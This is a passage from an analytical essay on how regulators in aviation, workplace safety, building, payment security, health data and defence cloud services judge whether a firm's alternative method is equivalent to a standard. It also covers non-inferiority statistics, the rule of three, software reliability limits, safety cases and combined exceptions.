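The burden of proof also varies. Section 21.21 does not specify how strong the applicant's evidence must be. But according to the eCFR, a company that wants to operate a rocket launch site must follow each requirement unless it "clearly and convincingly demonstrates" that its alternative is equally safe. Evidence that makes equivalence only slightly more likely than not would be insufficient.

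### Means of compliance for small aircraft

In 2013 Congress told the FAA to replace its prescriptive rules for small aeroplanes with performance-based ones. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) did so in Part 23, which covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds. It made consensus standards one way to meet the new rules and let applicants propose their own methods.

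Section 23.2010 of the FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2020) requires an applicant to use a means of compliance that the FAA has accepted, which can be a consensus standard or the applicant's own document. Both have to satisfy the same rule, so the applicant does not need to prove that its document is equivalent to the standard.

Some of the rules are easy to test. A slow aeroplane with up to six passenger seats that operates from land must climb at a gradient of at least 8.3 per cent with all engines running, which a test flight can check. Other rules need interpretation. The aeroplane must be controllable without "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength", so someone has to decide how much force on the controls would take exceptional strength. A consensus standard supplies that kind of detail. A firm that writes its own means of compliance has to supply it too, and persuade the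 FAA that the limits it chose are right.

In an advisory circular, the FAA (2017) wrote that such a firm's proposal must meet the safety intent of the rule and maintain the level of safety in Part 23. A firm departing from a means of compliance that the FAA has already accepted should identify the portions it will not follow, describe what it will do instead and explain why that satisfies the rule. This gap analysis resembles the list of differences that the NRC has required from applicants who depart from its Standard Review Plan.

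The FAA based the new requirements on the last prescriptive version of Part 23. According to the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), it raised the required level of safety only for icing and loss of control. An applicant can therefore read the old rules to see roughly how safe its aeroplane has to be, and in many cases can use them as its means of compliance.

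FAA staff don't examine every proposal equally closely. When they decide whether one needs an issue paper, they consider the safety risk, how controversial the method is, the technical quality of the proposal and the applicant's technical ability. A first-time applicant may therefore face more scrutiny than an established manufacturer with the same idea. That is reasonable if the manufacturer's record is relevant to this particular method, and less so if its experience is with a different kind of aircraft. The FAA also warned applicants that a new method could take more time, and said it would not give a firm's document to third parties without permission. It suggested that firms could offer their methods to a standards body, which would open them to outside objections for the first time.

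The FAA requires corrections even to consensus standards before it will accept them. Its *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), which took effect on 18 November 2026, lists particular editions of standards from ASTM International, with the changes that the agency requires. Some changes are small, such as replacing "should" with "must" in a guide to electrical loads, but others are more substantial. The FAA does not accept the tables in one standard that set out which requirements apply to which aircraft, and will decide that itself. It also doesn't count "descent arrest systems", such as whole-aircraft parachutes, as meeting the current rule on stalls and spins, so a company that wanted to repeat Cirrus's argument today would need to rely on how the aeroplane flies.

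One of the changes concerns a standard on design loads, which offers simplified calculation methods in four appendices. An applicant that uses the methods in the first three must use them together and in full. Each method makes assumptions that the others may depend on. If a designer took the most lenient formula from each method, every calculation might look correct on its own, but the wing could still be too weak. The same problem can arise whenever a firm follows most of a standard but replaces a few clauses, because a clause that looks redundant may make up for a weakness elsewhere.

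The FAA accepted these standards only for traditional aeroplanes. Designers of uncrewed or vertical take-off aircraft may have to propose their own means of compliance. These applicants have the least operating experience to support a claim of equivalence, and the standards are least likely to suit their aircraft.

### Workplace variances

American employers can depart from a workplace safety standard if they get a "variance" from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). For a permanent variance, the employer must prove "by a preponderance of the evidence" that its own method would make the workplace at least as safe and healthful as the standard would. This means showing that the claim is more likely true than not, so the employer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

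The employer has to describe its method, name the workplaces where it will use it and show how it protects workers as well as the standard does. OSHA also requires the employer, in 29 CFR 1905.11, to certify that it has told its employees about the application and given them a copy. This matters because the employees bear the risk if the employer is wrong, and they may know things about the work that the application omits. In aviation, the passengers who depend on a finding of equivalent safety have no similar role.

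OSHA staff review the evidence and may visit the workplace to check it. According to OSHA's *What is a variance?*, if the agency agrees, its order sets out the employer's duties and explains exactly how the method differs from the standard. An inspector can then check the employer against the order as they would against a standard. OSHA describes a variance as permission to depart from the standard under specified conditions. It does not exempt the employer from the standard, except in cases involving national defence.

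A firm with a new method may not have enough evidence for a permanent variance, and it can't gather that evidence by using the method without permission. OSHA can grant an experimental variance, which lets an employer try a new safety technique in close cooperation with the agency. An employer who only needs more time to comply can ask for a temporary variance. OSHA can grant either kind without deciding that the method is already as good as the standard. OSHA's *Variance Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2024) updated the agency's instructions for the whole programme.

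Employers can propose another way of protecting their workers, but OSHA turns down some requests without comparing the proposed method with the one in its standard. OSHA's *Denied and Withdrawn Variance Applications for 1995-2017* lists an application from the contractor J. W. Fowler to use compressed air above 50 pounds per square inch, which the agency denied because the variance was no longer necessary. Wahlco asked for an exemption from the "general-duty clause", which requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards even where no specific standard applies. OSHA replied that it grants no variances from that clause.

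### British codes of practice and the burden of proof

In Great Britain an employer can often use its own method without asking permission. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the regulations under it set legal duties. With a minister's consent, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) approves codes of practice that explain how to meet those duties. One code covers the control of legionella bacteria in water systems. Under section 17 of the Act, failing to follow a code is not in itself an offence.

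The code matters if the employer is prosecuted. Suppose a code calls for a competent person to examine a machine every six months, a factory relies on sensors instead, and HSE prosecutes after someone is injured. If the prosecution proves that the factory didn't follow a relevant provision of the code, the court must treat that part of the case as proved unless it is satisfied that the factory complied with the law "otherwise than by way of observance" of the code. The factory has to show that it met the underlying duty. Showing that its sensors were equivalent to the six-monthly examination would be an obvious way to argue this, but the law doesn't require it.

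Many of these duties require an employer to do whatever is reasonably practicable. Under section 40 of the Act, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. A published code makes this proof harder for a firm that departed from it, because the code is evidence that other employers could take the precautions it describes.

Section 17 presumes against a firm that departs from the code, which is the reverse of the European presumption of conformity. In practice, HSE also tells employers in its codes that following the advice is enough to comply with the law on the specific matters covered.

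This approach saves time for employers and for HSE, which doesn't have to review thousands of harmless substitutions. But the test may come years after the firm made its choice, and after someone has been hurt. HSE inspectors can serve an improvement notice earlier, but they first have to discover the problem. Section 17 doesn't require employers to write down their reasons for departing from the code, but a sensible employer would, because an explanation prepared after an accident will carry less weight.

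### Buildings and the deemed-to-satisfy comparison

Australia's National Construction Code sets performance requirements for buildings and provides "deemed-to-satisfy" designs, which the authorities accept as meeting them. A developer that wants to depart from these designs can offer a "performance solution", but must show that it either meets the performance requirements directly or is "at least equivalent" to the deemed-to-satisfy provisions. Acceptable evidence includes test results, recognised calculation methods, expert judgement and a comparison with a deemed-to-satisfy design.

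Fire escapes show how the comparison works. In an office with two exits, the deemed-to-satisfy rules generally allow people to be up to 40 metres from the nearest one. Suppose an architect wants 50 metres and offers stronger smoke extraction in return. An engineer models the same fire in two versions of the building, one that follows the rules and one that follows the architect's plan:

| | Design that follows the rules | Architect's design |
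|---|---|---|
| Time before smoke blocks the route | 240 seconds | 290 seconds |
| Time people need to get out | 180 seconds | 205 seconds |
| Margin | 60 seconds | 85 seconds |

On these invented figures the architect's design is better, even though people have further to walk. The engineer doesn't need to know how much margin is enough in absolute terms. If the model makes smoke spread too slowly in both designs, some of the error cancels out, but not all of it, because the architect's design relies on fans that might fail and the other design may have none. The engineer should also model the fire with a fan out of action.

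The choice of comparison building can decide the result. The deemed-to-satisfy rules allow many different buildings, some safer than others, and an engineer who wants a favourable answer could pick one of the weakest. The code gives some protection against this by requiring the design team to set the acceptance criteria before the analysis, in a brief prepared with the relevant stakeholders, which can include the fire service. The engineer then carries out the analysis, compares the results with the criteria and writes a final report. A team that agreed in advance on the comparison building and the fires to be modelled would find it difficult to change them after seeing the results.

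State and territory laws determine who approves the solution, usually a building surveyor or certifier, and approval normally comes before construction. In much of the country, the certifier can be a private practitioner paid by the client. The developer must produce the evidence, but the quality of the decision depends on whether the certifier can understand a fire model and is willing to reject one.

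### Payment cards and the customised approach

Companies that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A council founded by the major card brands publishes the standard, and the brands enforce it through contracts. Version 4, released in 2022, introduced a "customised approach" that lets a company replace a prescribed control with its own. The standard states an objective for most requirements, and the company's control must meet it. The council also expects the control to provide at least as much security as the prescribed one.

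For example, one requirement calls for passwords of at least 12 characters, or eight if the system can't handle 12, with both letters and numbers. The objective is to prevent attackers from finding a working password by trying a huge number of guesses. A company might meet this objective with a different login technology, but it would have to defend against both attackers who guess on the login page and attackers who have stolen the password database, because the objective covers both.

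As evidence for each customised control, the company must complete a "controls matrix" that describes what the control is, where and when it operates, who is responsible for it and how it meets the objective. It must also do a targeted risk analysis, which identifies the harm that the original requirement would prevent (the "mischief" in the council's template) and examines whether the new control changes the likelihood or impact of that harm. Senior management must approve the analysis, and the company must repeat it at least once a year. The company must also test the control and monitor whether it keeps working.

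An assessor then reviews all this and devises tests for the control, because the standard's own test procedures apply only to the prescribed one. This is demanding because the assessor has to work out how a new login system, for example, could fail, whereas a 12-character password requirement can be checked by looking at a setting. The council bars assessors from assessing a customised control that they helped to design or install. But the company usually chooses and pays its assessor, and two assessors could devise tests of very different difficulty for the same control.

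Companies don't need approval before they start using a customised control, though they would be wise to speak to their assessor first. Smaller companies that complete a self-assessment questionnaire can't use the approach unless they move to a full assessment. The approach also can't be used for a few requirements, including the ban on keeping certain sensitive card data after the bank has authorised a payment. The council has in effect decided that no other control could make up for storing that data.

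PCI DSS separately allows a company that can't meet a requirement because of a technical or business constraint to use a "compensating control", which must go beyond the standard's other requirements. A company therefore can't offer a firewall as compensation for missing encryption if the standard already requires the firewall. Regulators in other fields could usefully adopt this condition, because without it a firm can count the same safeguard twice.

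### Health data and "addressable" measures

The US health-data security rule, which implements the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), gives firms much more freedom. It applies to electronic health information held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors. Some of its measures are "required", while others, such as encryption of stored records and automatic logoff from an unattended computer, are "addressable".

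Under 45 CFR 164.306, an organisation must assess whether an addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances, taking into account its size, its technical systems, the cost and the risk to patients' data. If the measure is reasonable and appropriate, the organisation must adopt it. If not, the organisation must document why and adopt an "equivalent alternative measure" if that is reasonable and appropriate. An organisation can therefore lawfully adopt neither the listed measure nor an alternative.

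The organisation makes all these decisions itself. It doesn't send its reasoning to the regulator, the Department of Health and Human Services, but it must keep the documents for six years, and the department may ask for them after a breach, a complaint or an audit. The rule also doesn't define "equivalent", so a clinic could replace encryption with locked rooms and argue that the locks protect its computers, even though they wouldn't protect a laptop that a doctor takes home.

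Enforcement has been difficult too. The department fined the M. D. Anderson cancer centre in Texas about $4.3 million after the theft of a laptop and the loss of two memory sticks, none of them encrypted. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the penalty. The court held that the rule required the centre to have an encryption mechanism, which it had, but did not require that mechanism to protect every device. A regulator that wants to judge a substitute by its results needs a rule that requires those results.

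In January 2025 the department published a proposal to end the distinction and make nearly all of the measures compulsory, with limited exceptions. It argued that some organisations were treating "addressable" as "optional", and that growing cyberattacks on health care made a firmer minimum necessary. The change would in effect end case-by-case judgement by the organisations themselves. A small rural clinic and a national insurer would have to meet many of the same requirements, although some clinics may have had good reasons for doing something different. Public comments closed in March 2025, and the addressable category applies until a final rule removing it takes effect.

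### Cloud services and the Pentagon's full match

The US Defense Department went furthest in defining equivalence. Its contractors often keep sensitive but unclassified military information on commercial cloud services. Since 2016, a standard contract clause has required these services to meet security requirements "equivalent" to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal government's programme for approving cloud services. The clause did not specify how a provider should prove equivalence, and contractors could end up relying on the provider's own assurance.

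In December 2023 the department closed this gap with a memorandum. A cloud service without FedRAMP authorisation now had to comply with 100 per cent of the Moderate baseline, which contains more than 300 controls, and an outside assessor recognised by FedRAMP had to confirm that it did. The provider also had to give the contractor a body of evidence that included its security plan and the assessor's report. If the assessor found a control missing, the provider had to correct the problem and have the assessor verify the correction, rather than just promise to add the control later.

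This made the equivalent harder to achieve than the original in one respect. A federal agency can authorise a service under FedRAMP while some weaknesses remain, as long as the provider has a plan for fixing them, but a service seeking equivalence had no such allowance. The reason for the difference is that a government official looks at the remaining weaknesses and accepts the risk when an agency authorises a service. Nobody in government does this for an equivalent service, because the contractor approves its use. The department also had reason to distrust self-assessment, since its inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors had not consistently put required security controls in place.

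The test allows almost no variation in method. A provider that protected data just as well by other means would still fail if it lacked one of the listed controls. "Equivalent" here means that the service meets the same standard without the official approval. That makes the claim easier to check, which suits a department that has thousands of contractors and can't study each provider's reasoning. The test would work poorly in a field where the standard is out of date or better methods are appearing quickly.

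The department later built the policy into its contractor certification programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. The programme's rule, which took effect in December 2024, allows a contractor to keep this kind of information on a service that either has FedRAMP Moderate authorisation or is equivalent under the department's policy.

### Who decides, and when

| Test | What the firm must show | Who decides | Approval before use? |
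|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft, 14 CFR 21.21 | Other features make up for the unmet rule and give equivalent safety | FAA | Yes |
| US small aircraft, Part 23 | Its method meets the intent of the rule and keeps Part 23's level of safety | FAA | Yes |
| US permanent workplace variance | More likely than not, workers are at least as safe as under the standard | OSHA | Yes |
| British code of practice | If prosecuted, that it met the legal duty in another way | Criminal court | No |
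| Australian performance solution | It meets the performance requirement or at least equals a deemed-to-satisfy design | Building surveyor, certifier or other authority | Normally |
| PCI DSS customised approach | Its control meets the stated objective | Outside or specially trained internal assessor | No |
| HIPAA addressable measure | On request, documents showing why the listed measure was unsuitable and what replaced it, if anything | The organisation itself, subject to later enforcement | No |
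| Pentagon cloud equivalency | Every control in the baseline is in place | Outside assessor checks; contractor approves use | Yes, by the contractor |

The HIPAA rule gives the firm the most discretion, letting it decide whether the listed measure suits it, whether a substitute is good enough and whether it needs one at all. British employers also judge their own methods at first, but they know they would have to prove their case in court. A company using the customised approach can run its control for months on its own judgement before an assessor tests it. A defence contractor decides whether to use a cloud service, but it can't decide that a missing control is unimportant.

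## When equivalence can be shown: the arguments and the statistics

Regulators who accept substitutes assume that a firm can show how its method compares with the standard, but sometimes the firm can't, however good its method is. People also disagree about whether regulators should let firms try.

### Why allow substitutes

Standards lag behind technology, and the delay can keep out tools that would make a system safer. In July 2026, an American reactor designer was still working to a 1991 standard for protection systems. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of space missions that used old computers with little memory, partly because newer ones took so long to certify. Faster machines would arguably have let programmers use more modern methods.

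Established companies also have a large say in many standards. Even a committee that meets ANSI's usual test of balance can give producers a third of the seats, and producers whose designs already pass have little reason to vote for a clause that would help a rival. They may exclude new designs without intending to, because people write down the methods they know, and those methods often don't suit a design that nobody on the committee has built. The FAA's accepted standards for small aeroplanes, for example, cover only traditional designs.

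A standard may also cost more than its protection is worth. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, recommends stricter practices for more critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found little hard evidence that such practices improve the chances of success. Users of the standard had not even agreed on what level of reliability to infer from following them. A firm could reasonably ask to spend the money on something with a clearer benefit, but it would have difficulty proving equivalence because nobody has measured the benefit it has to match.

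Some economists and lawyers would avoid the problem by replacing prescriptive standards with performance standards. In a Mercatus Center paper, Montgomery and McLaughlin set out principles for deciding when an agency should make this change, with examples from the FAA and the Federal Railroad Administration.

### Why insist on the standard

The evidence for that approach is thinner than its popularity suggests. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, wrote that the reasons for supporting it "remain largely theoretical and conjectural", because researchers have done little empirical work on its strengths and weaknesses. He doesn't reject the approach, but he wants officials to consider how they would enforce it and what side effects it might have, and to examine the alternatives just as carefully.

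Firms may aim at the measurement instead of the result. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during it. A bad result may also take years to appear, as it did with New Zealand's leaking homes. *Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, summarises a workshop on when performance standards can work. For a regulator judging a substitute, the most important condition is that somebody can measure the result in time to act on it.

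If nobody can show equivalence, the regulator may require each firm to plan for safety and carry out its plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) examined this approach in *Management-Based Regulation*. It is attractive where firms in an industry differ so much that a single method would suit few of them, but the regulator depends heavily on what each firm reports about itself.

The firm also knows more than the regulator about how its method might fail and how much money it would save. A firm with a better method and a firm with a cheaper, worse one will both want permission to depart from the standard, and their applications may look alike. A compulsory standard avoids this problem because both firms must follow it.

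The regulator also has to judge each new substitute. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) used "rules" for laws whose content is set before people act, such as a speed limit, and "standards" for laws whose content is set afterwards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A consensus standard that a regulator has made binding is therefore a rule in his sense. A detailed rule takes more work to write than an open-ended test, but the government writes it only once, while firms and officials have to work out what an open-ended test means in each case.

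Suppose a detailed standard costs a committee $10 million to write, while reviewing one firm's own method costs $500,000. Reviewing five firms' methods would cost $2.5 million, less than writing the standard, but reviewing 100 would cost $50 million. On this argument, regulators should judge unusual designs individually and write general rules for common ones, as the NRC did when it wrote the criteria for peened welds into its regulations.

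Regulators can reduce the uncertainty of an open-ended test without writing a general rule. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treated how precise a law is and when its details are set as separate questions. An OSHA variance order, for example, can be as detailed as a code, and the employer receives it before relying on the new method, though someone must still work out those details for a single employer. Making the standard the default also helps, because most firms will follow it to save trouble and only those with a lot to gain will pay to argue for an equivalent.

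A common method lets firms learn from each other's failures. If 50 firms use the same valve and one discovers a fault, the other 49 can check theirs, and a regulator can see which firm has an unusual number of failures. A firm that uses its own valve design has to learn from its own accidents. Outsiders have also had no chance to object to the firm's method. A regulator could publish the proposal for comment, but firms often regard such details as trade secrets.

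### Finding no difference

A small test can easily show no statistically significant difference between a firm's method and the standard, even when one is much worse. A firm may announce from such a result that the two are equivalent.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but the researchers used 100, which gave them only a 5 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their results were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points between the cure rates.

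The same mistake can hide a benefit. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a statistically significant effect, but together the trials showed a 22 per cent reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to appreciate the main drug, streptokinase, because most of the trials were individually too small to detect its effect.

### A margin fixed in advance

Medical researchers deal with this by using a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new treatment could be worse than the old one by more than a stated amount, called the margin. As *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (2022) explains, they set the margin in advance and then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the treatments. A 95 per cent interval is, roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The new treatment passes only if no part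 of that range is worse than the margin.

Consider again the invented crack inspection in which the Code's method finds 95 out of 100 dangerous cracks and an owner's quicker method finds 92. Suppose the regulator has agreed to accept a loss of up to five percentage points, and the owner tries each method on a separate set of cracks. If the detection rates stay the same, the result depends on the number of cracks:

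| Cracks per method | Code's method finds | Quicker method finds | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points | Statistically significant difference? | Passes with a margin of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 92 | −9.8 to +3.8 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 950 | 920 | −5.2 to −0.8 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,840 | −4.5 to −1.5 | Yes | Yes |

With 100 cracks, the owner could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the quicker method might miss almost ten more cracks in every hundred. With 2,000 cracks, the quicker method is clearly worse, but it passes the five-point margin because the data make a larger loss very unlikely. The owner has to set the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, an owner who had seen the 100-crack result could choose a margin of ten points and pass.

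The main American guidance on such trials is the Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). According to *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy (PERT)* (2026), one method it recommends starts with earlier trials of the old drug against a placebo. Researchers take the low end of the confidence interval from those trials as the smallest benefit the old drug plausibly has. They then set the margin so that the new drug keeps a meaningful share of that benefit, typically at least half. If the old drug cures at least 20 more patients per 100 than a placebo, the margin should usually be no more than 10 per 100.

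Researchers may still be tempted to choose a wide margin because it allows a smaller and cheaper trial. A study of registered and published trials concluded that the choice of non-inferiority margin does not protect against degradation of treatment effects on average (*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*).

Most safety standards have never been tested against having no standard, the way a drug is tested against a placebo. Regulators therefore rarely know how many accidents a welding or software standard prevents, so they can't set the margin at half of that benefit. They have to set it by judgement or use an overall limit on risk, as the NRC did when it let owners inspect reactor vessels less often.

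A badly designed test can also help a firm. *Through the looking glass*, an article on non-inferiority trials, warns that a trial may be unable to distinguish a treatment that works from one that doesn't, so a new treatment may pass even if it is ineffective. A poor inspection method could pass in the same way if every crack in the test were large enough for anyone to see. European drug regulators suggest including a placebo group where this is ethical, and an engineer could include a deliberately crude inspection method. If the crude method does as well as the standard method and the firm's alternative, the test is too easy.

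Careless conduct can have the same effect. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, the chance of wrongly declaring a treatment non-inferior can rise from 2.5 per cent to as much as 8–10 per cent if a tenth of patients switch to the other treatment but researchers count them in their original group. The crack test would have this problem if inspectors using the quicker method switched to the Code's method whenever they were unsure.

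### The rule of three

Non-inferiority tests work best for common events. Suppose the standard method leads to one accident in every 10,000 uses, and the regulator would tolerate at most one more per 10,000. A firm whose method was exactly as safe would need about 200,000 uses of each method to have a 90 per cent chance of passing.

Firms more often point to a record with no accidents at all. If each use has the same probability *p* of failure, and the uses are independent, the probability of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that would give such a clean record only a 5 per cent chance:

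(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 uses without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were claiming no deaths or even no complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can say only that the risk of death is probably below 5 per cent.

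The rule also gives an advantage to firms that follow a common standard. If 50 firms use the same method in similar conditions and each has 600 clean uses, they have 30,000 between them. A firm with its own method has only 600, which is enough to show a rate below one in 200. Its method may be just as safe, but the firm would need 50 times as long to collect the same evidence.

Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine probabilities. For example, if ten parts each pass 30,000 tests, adding their separate bounds gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the total failure rate. Analysing all 300,000 tests together lowers that bound to one in 10,000.

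The rule also ignores anything the firm knew before testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use all the available information, and warns that different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. Using prior knowledge is sensible if a firm has changed only the colour of a well-understood valve. If the method is new, the regulator and the firm may disagree about what was known beforehand, and the firm has to defend that too.

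### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

In civil aviation, some critical systems must have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was a reasonable target. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft may have many critical systems.

It is difficult to prove that software meets the target. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours, the observer would need to have already seen it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more must already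 be almost that confident in the program before the test begins.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

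Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold while total testing time increased nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use. Every repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out would take another long test run.

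These limits depend on the system. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test took a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing to reach a level that would take a system receiving ten inputs a second 1.14 million years. They warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, so the saving would often be smaller. Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out that testers then have to worry about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show.

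Requirements have become stricter too. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, was allowed to fail at most once in ten million demands, while the proposed British version of a newer reactor, the EPR, required at most one failure in a billion. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

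A firm might try to get around the problem by having three teams write separate programs and using the majority answer. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But the firm can't check that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours, which is 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A tester who ran them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure.

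Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers tend to get the same hard cases wrong.

A developer's good record gives only limited confidence in its next product. Suppose a firm has used its own process ten times and every product has met the target. For someone who starts with no other knowledge, the formula Littlewood and Strigini used gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next product will also meet it. That leaves an 8 per cent chance of failure, even on the optimistic assumption that the next product resembles the earlier ones. Combining this record with a clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic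 improvement.

### Arguing from mechanism and process

For rare harms, neither the firm nor the regulator can compare the methods by counting accidents under each. The firm has to explain how the harm would happen and show that its method interrupts the sequence as well as the standard does. The owners who wanted longer gaps between weld inspections did this with their model of how flaws grow, and engineers could check many of the model's steps with measurements.

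Evidence about process can show that the firm carried out the steps its argument relies on. If the argument assumes that inspectors can find a crack 5 millimetres deep, the firm should have records of their training and of how they performed on test pieces. These records are weak evidence of the accident rate, because inspectors may do their work well but look for the wrong thing.

A regulator can also reduce how much a firm has to prove. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however carefully its developers had worked. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms. A regulator could judge a substitute the same way, crediting it only with the reliability that tests can support and relying on an independent barrier for the rest.

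### What a safety case adds

Firms can set out this kind of argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear, rail and defence organisations have long used safety cases, and some AI developers now write them. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explained that no system is dependable in every respect and in all conditions, so a useful claim has to specify what it covers.

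*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the US Defense Department. Its top-level claim is that a system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks" while operating within its defined scope. Developers have to support this claim with arguments and evidence, and keep checking it after deployment because the system or its surroundings may change.

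A firm claiming equivalence can use a safety case to show what each piece of evidence is for. In a gap analysis, the firm might record only that it has replaced a monthly inspection with a sensor. In a safety case, it would also state that the inspection exists to catch corrosion, that the sensor detects corrosion before it becomes dangerous, and that someone will act on the alarm. A reviewer who doubts the last step can ask for evidence about the people who respond to alarms rather than reject the whole proposal.

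But the firm chooses the claims and the evidence, and it wants a particular answer. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod is an example. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and missed serious fire hazards.

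A safety case can also give a precise number too much weight. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety, and that expert judgement will probably continue to play an important part. Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but doesn't know how often it fails if that claim is wrong. A cautious regulator would assume that it then fails every time, and would put the overall chance of failure at about one in 100, which is 100 times the claimed figure. To get much closer to one in 10,000, the engineer needs better evidence for the assumptions behind the claim, and a longer test alone may not provide it.

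When specialists divide a safety case among themselves, they can miss risks that span their fields. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board that checks its mechanical parts. Both find the robot acceptable, but neither considers whether someone could make it move dangerously by feeding its sensors misleading data.

### When harmless exceptions combine

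Firms usually ask for exceptions one at a time, so a regulator may judge each one correctly and still approve a combination that makes the plant unsafe.

Small losses may add up over successive replacements, which drug researchers call "biocreep". *A victim of its own progress* (2026) explains that drug B may be slightly worse than drug A but still pass a non-inferiority test against it, and drug C may then do the same against drug B. If each new drug keeps 90 per cent of the previous one's benefit, the fourth replacement keeps only about 66 per cent of the original's. The same could happen to an inspection programme if each new method had to match only the one it replaced. The remedy is to compare every new method with the original standard, or with the evidence that showed the original worked.

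Exceptions can also interact, and comparing each one separately with the original standard won't reveal this. Littlewood and Strigini gave a mechanical example, in which strengthening one part of a structure shifts the strain to another part that can't bear it.

Suppose a standard requires three protections against excess pressure in a chemical plant. An alarm alerts an operator, an automatic system shuts the plant down if the operator doesn't stop the surge, and a relief valve releases the pressure if both fail. The operator fails one time in 20, the automatic system one time in 100 and the valve one time in 100. If these failures are independent, all three protections fail together once in 200,000 pressure surges. The regulator allows one such combined failure in 10,000 surges.

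The firm asks for two exceptions. It wants the alarm and the automatic system to share a sensor, which fails one time in 200. It also wants to test the valve once a year instead of once a month. A stuck valve would then stay stuck for about 12 times as long before anyone noticed, so the chance of finding it stuck when needed would rise to about 12 in 100. The approximate results are:

| Arrangement | All protections fail |
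|---|---|
| Standard as written | 1 in 200,000 surges |
| Shared sensor only | 1 in 20,000 |
| Yearly valve test only | 1 in 17,000 |
| Both exceptions | 1 in 1,700 |

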